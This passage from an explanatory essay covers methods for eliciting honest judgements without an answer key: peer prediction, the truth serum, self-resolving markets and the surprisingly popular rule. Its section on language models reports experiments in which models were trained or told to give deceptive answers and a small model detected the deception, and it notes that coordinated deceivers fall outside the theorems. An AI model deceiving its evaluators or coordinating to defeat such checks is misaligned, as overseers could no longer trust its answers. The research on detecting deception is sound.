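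Srinivasan and colleagues proved that a person cannot expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest and enough people report after them. The proof assumes that people are rational, share a prior and have evidence that is independent given the truth. Members who all read the same file do not have independent evidence, which is another reason to show them different parts of it.

The paper is purely theoretical, and its conclusion calls for experiments. A survey, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), is sceptical about the simpler idea of settling an ordinary market at its own closing price. In one such market, people bet on whether scientific findings would replicate, and the organisers settled the bets at the final prices because the replications took too long. The market was right about 75 per cent of the findings, but this is no evidence that a market can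 work without real results, because the traders had expected those results to decide their bets. The survey compares a market with no outside result to a financial bubble, in which an asset is worth only what the next person will pay.

### Tests on language models

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are useful for testing these methods because they can answer thousands of questions for which researchers hold the answers back. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, scored models with a form of peer prediction. A small "expert" model estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without help and then after seeing another model's answer. The second model's score is

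log P(first answer | second answer) − log P(first answer)

An answer scores well if it helps to predict what others say. In the earlier example of reference letters, one warm letter raised the probability that another would be warm from 0.59 to 0.62, so the first letter would score log(0.62/0.59), or about 0.05.

The researchers used 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, including mathematics, law and medicine, and consulted the answer key only to measure the results. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Asking a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers directly worked less well.

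In another test, the researchers told some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to deceive, then checked whether the scores differed between the two groups. Direct judging was worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the expert's size. This is the most encouraging experiment of its kind, because a weak model detected deception by much stronger ones without an answer key. However, the models date from 2024 and are far weaker than today's. The main theorems also cover only one participant who deceives alone, not several who coordinate.

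The surprisingly popular rule has done less well with language models. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) shuffled the answer options so that each was equally likely to be correct, and used the models' past answers to estimate how often they would agree. They proved that in this setting the correct answer's average lead is no larger under the rule than under a majority vote. The rule corrects for leanings that a crowd shares, and they argue that language models have less of the shared leaning that the rule exploits in people.

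Suppose a panel has no shared leaning, so that 70 per cent of its members say "worthy" about worthy candidates and 30 per cent say it about unworthy ones. If the prior probability that a candidate is worthy is 0.50, the members' average prediction of the share who will say "worthy" is 53 per cent for a worthy candidate and 47 per cent for an unworthy one. The surprisingly popular answer is then always the majority's answer. A committee should therefore collect predictions mainly when it suspects that its members all lean the same way.

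### Empty answers and shared mistakes

Members could call every candidate worthy without reading the files. If the committee pays for agreement, they all earn the maximum. The truth serum pays nothing for a unanimous answer that everyone predicted, because log(1/1) is 0, and a self-resolving market pays nothing because no forecast improves on the one before.

Honest members can earn more than that, but perhaps not much more. In the generous panel, the first part of the truth serum's score averages only 0.07 per member. If α is 1, the penalties for inaccurate predictions cancel this exactly, and the panel as a whole earns no more by being honest than by giving the same empty answer. A smaller α leaves a gain, but it has to be large enough to justify the effort of reading the file.

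Karger and colleagues suggest relying on a conscientious forecaster. If people know that at least one participant will always do the research, and expect careful research to lead everyone to the same answer, they must do the research too to match that participant's answer. This is plausible for deaths in a pandemic but less so for judgements of worth, since two careful readers of the same file often disagree.

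The truth serum also gives the same scores if every member reports the opposite of what she thinks and predicts the others' answers accordingly. Poisson's jury figures allowed the same reversal. Nobody is likely to organise such a scheme, but ruling it out requires an assumption from outside the scores.

A sincere mistake shared by everyone is more likely. If all the members confuse charm with worth, as in the earlier example, they can answer honestly, predict each other well and earn high scores for identifying charming people. The surprisingly popular rule can help if some members notice that charm is misleading their colleagues. Those members will predict more votes for a charming candidate than the candidate receives, just as people who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania expect others to choose Philadelphia. If nobody notices, the predictions will not reveal the mistake.
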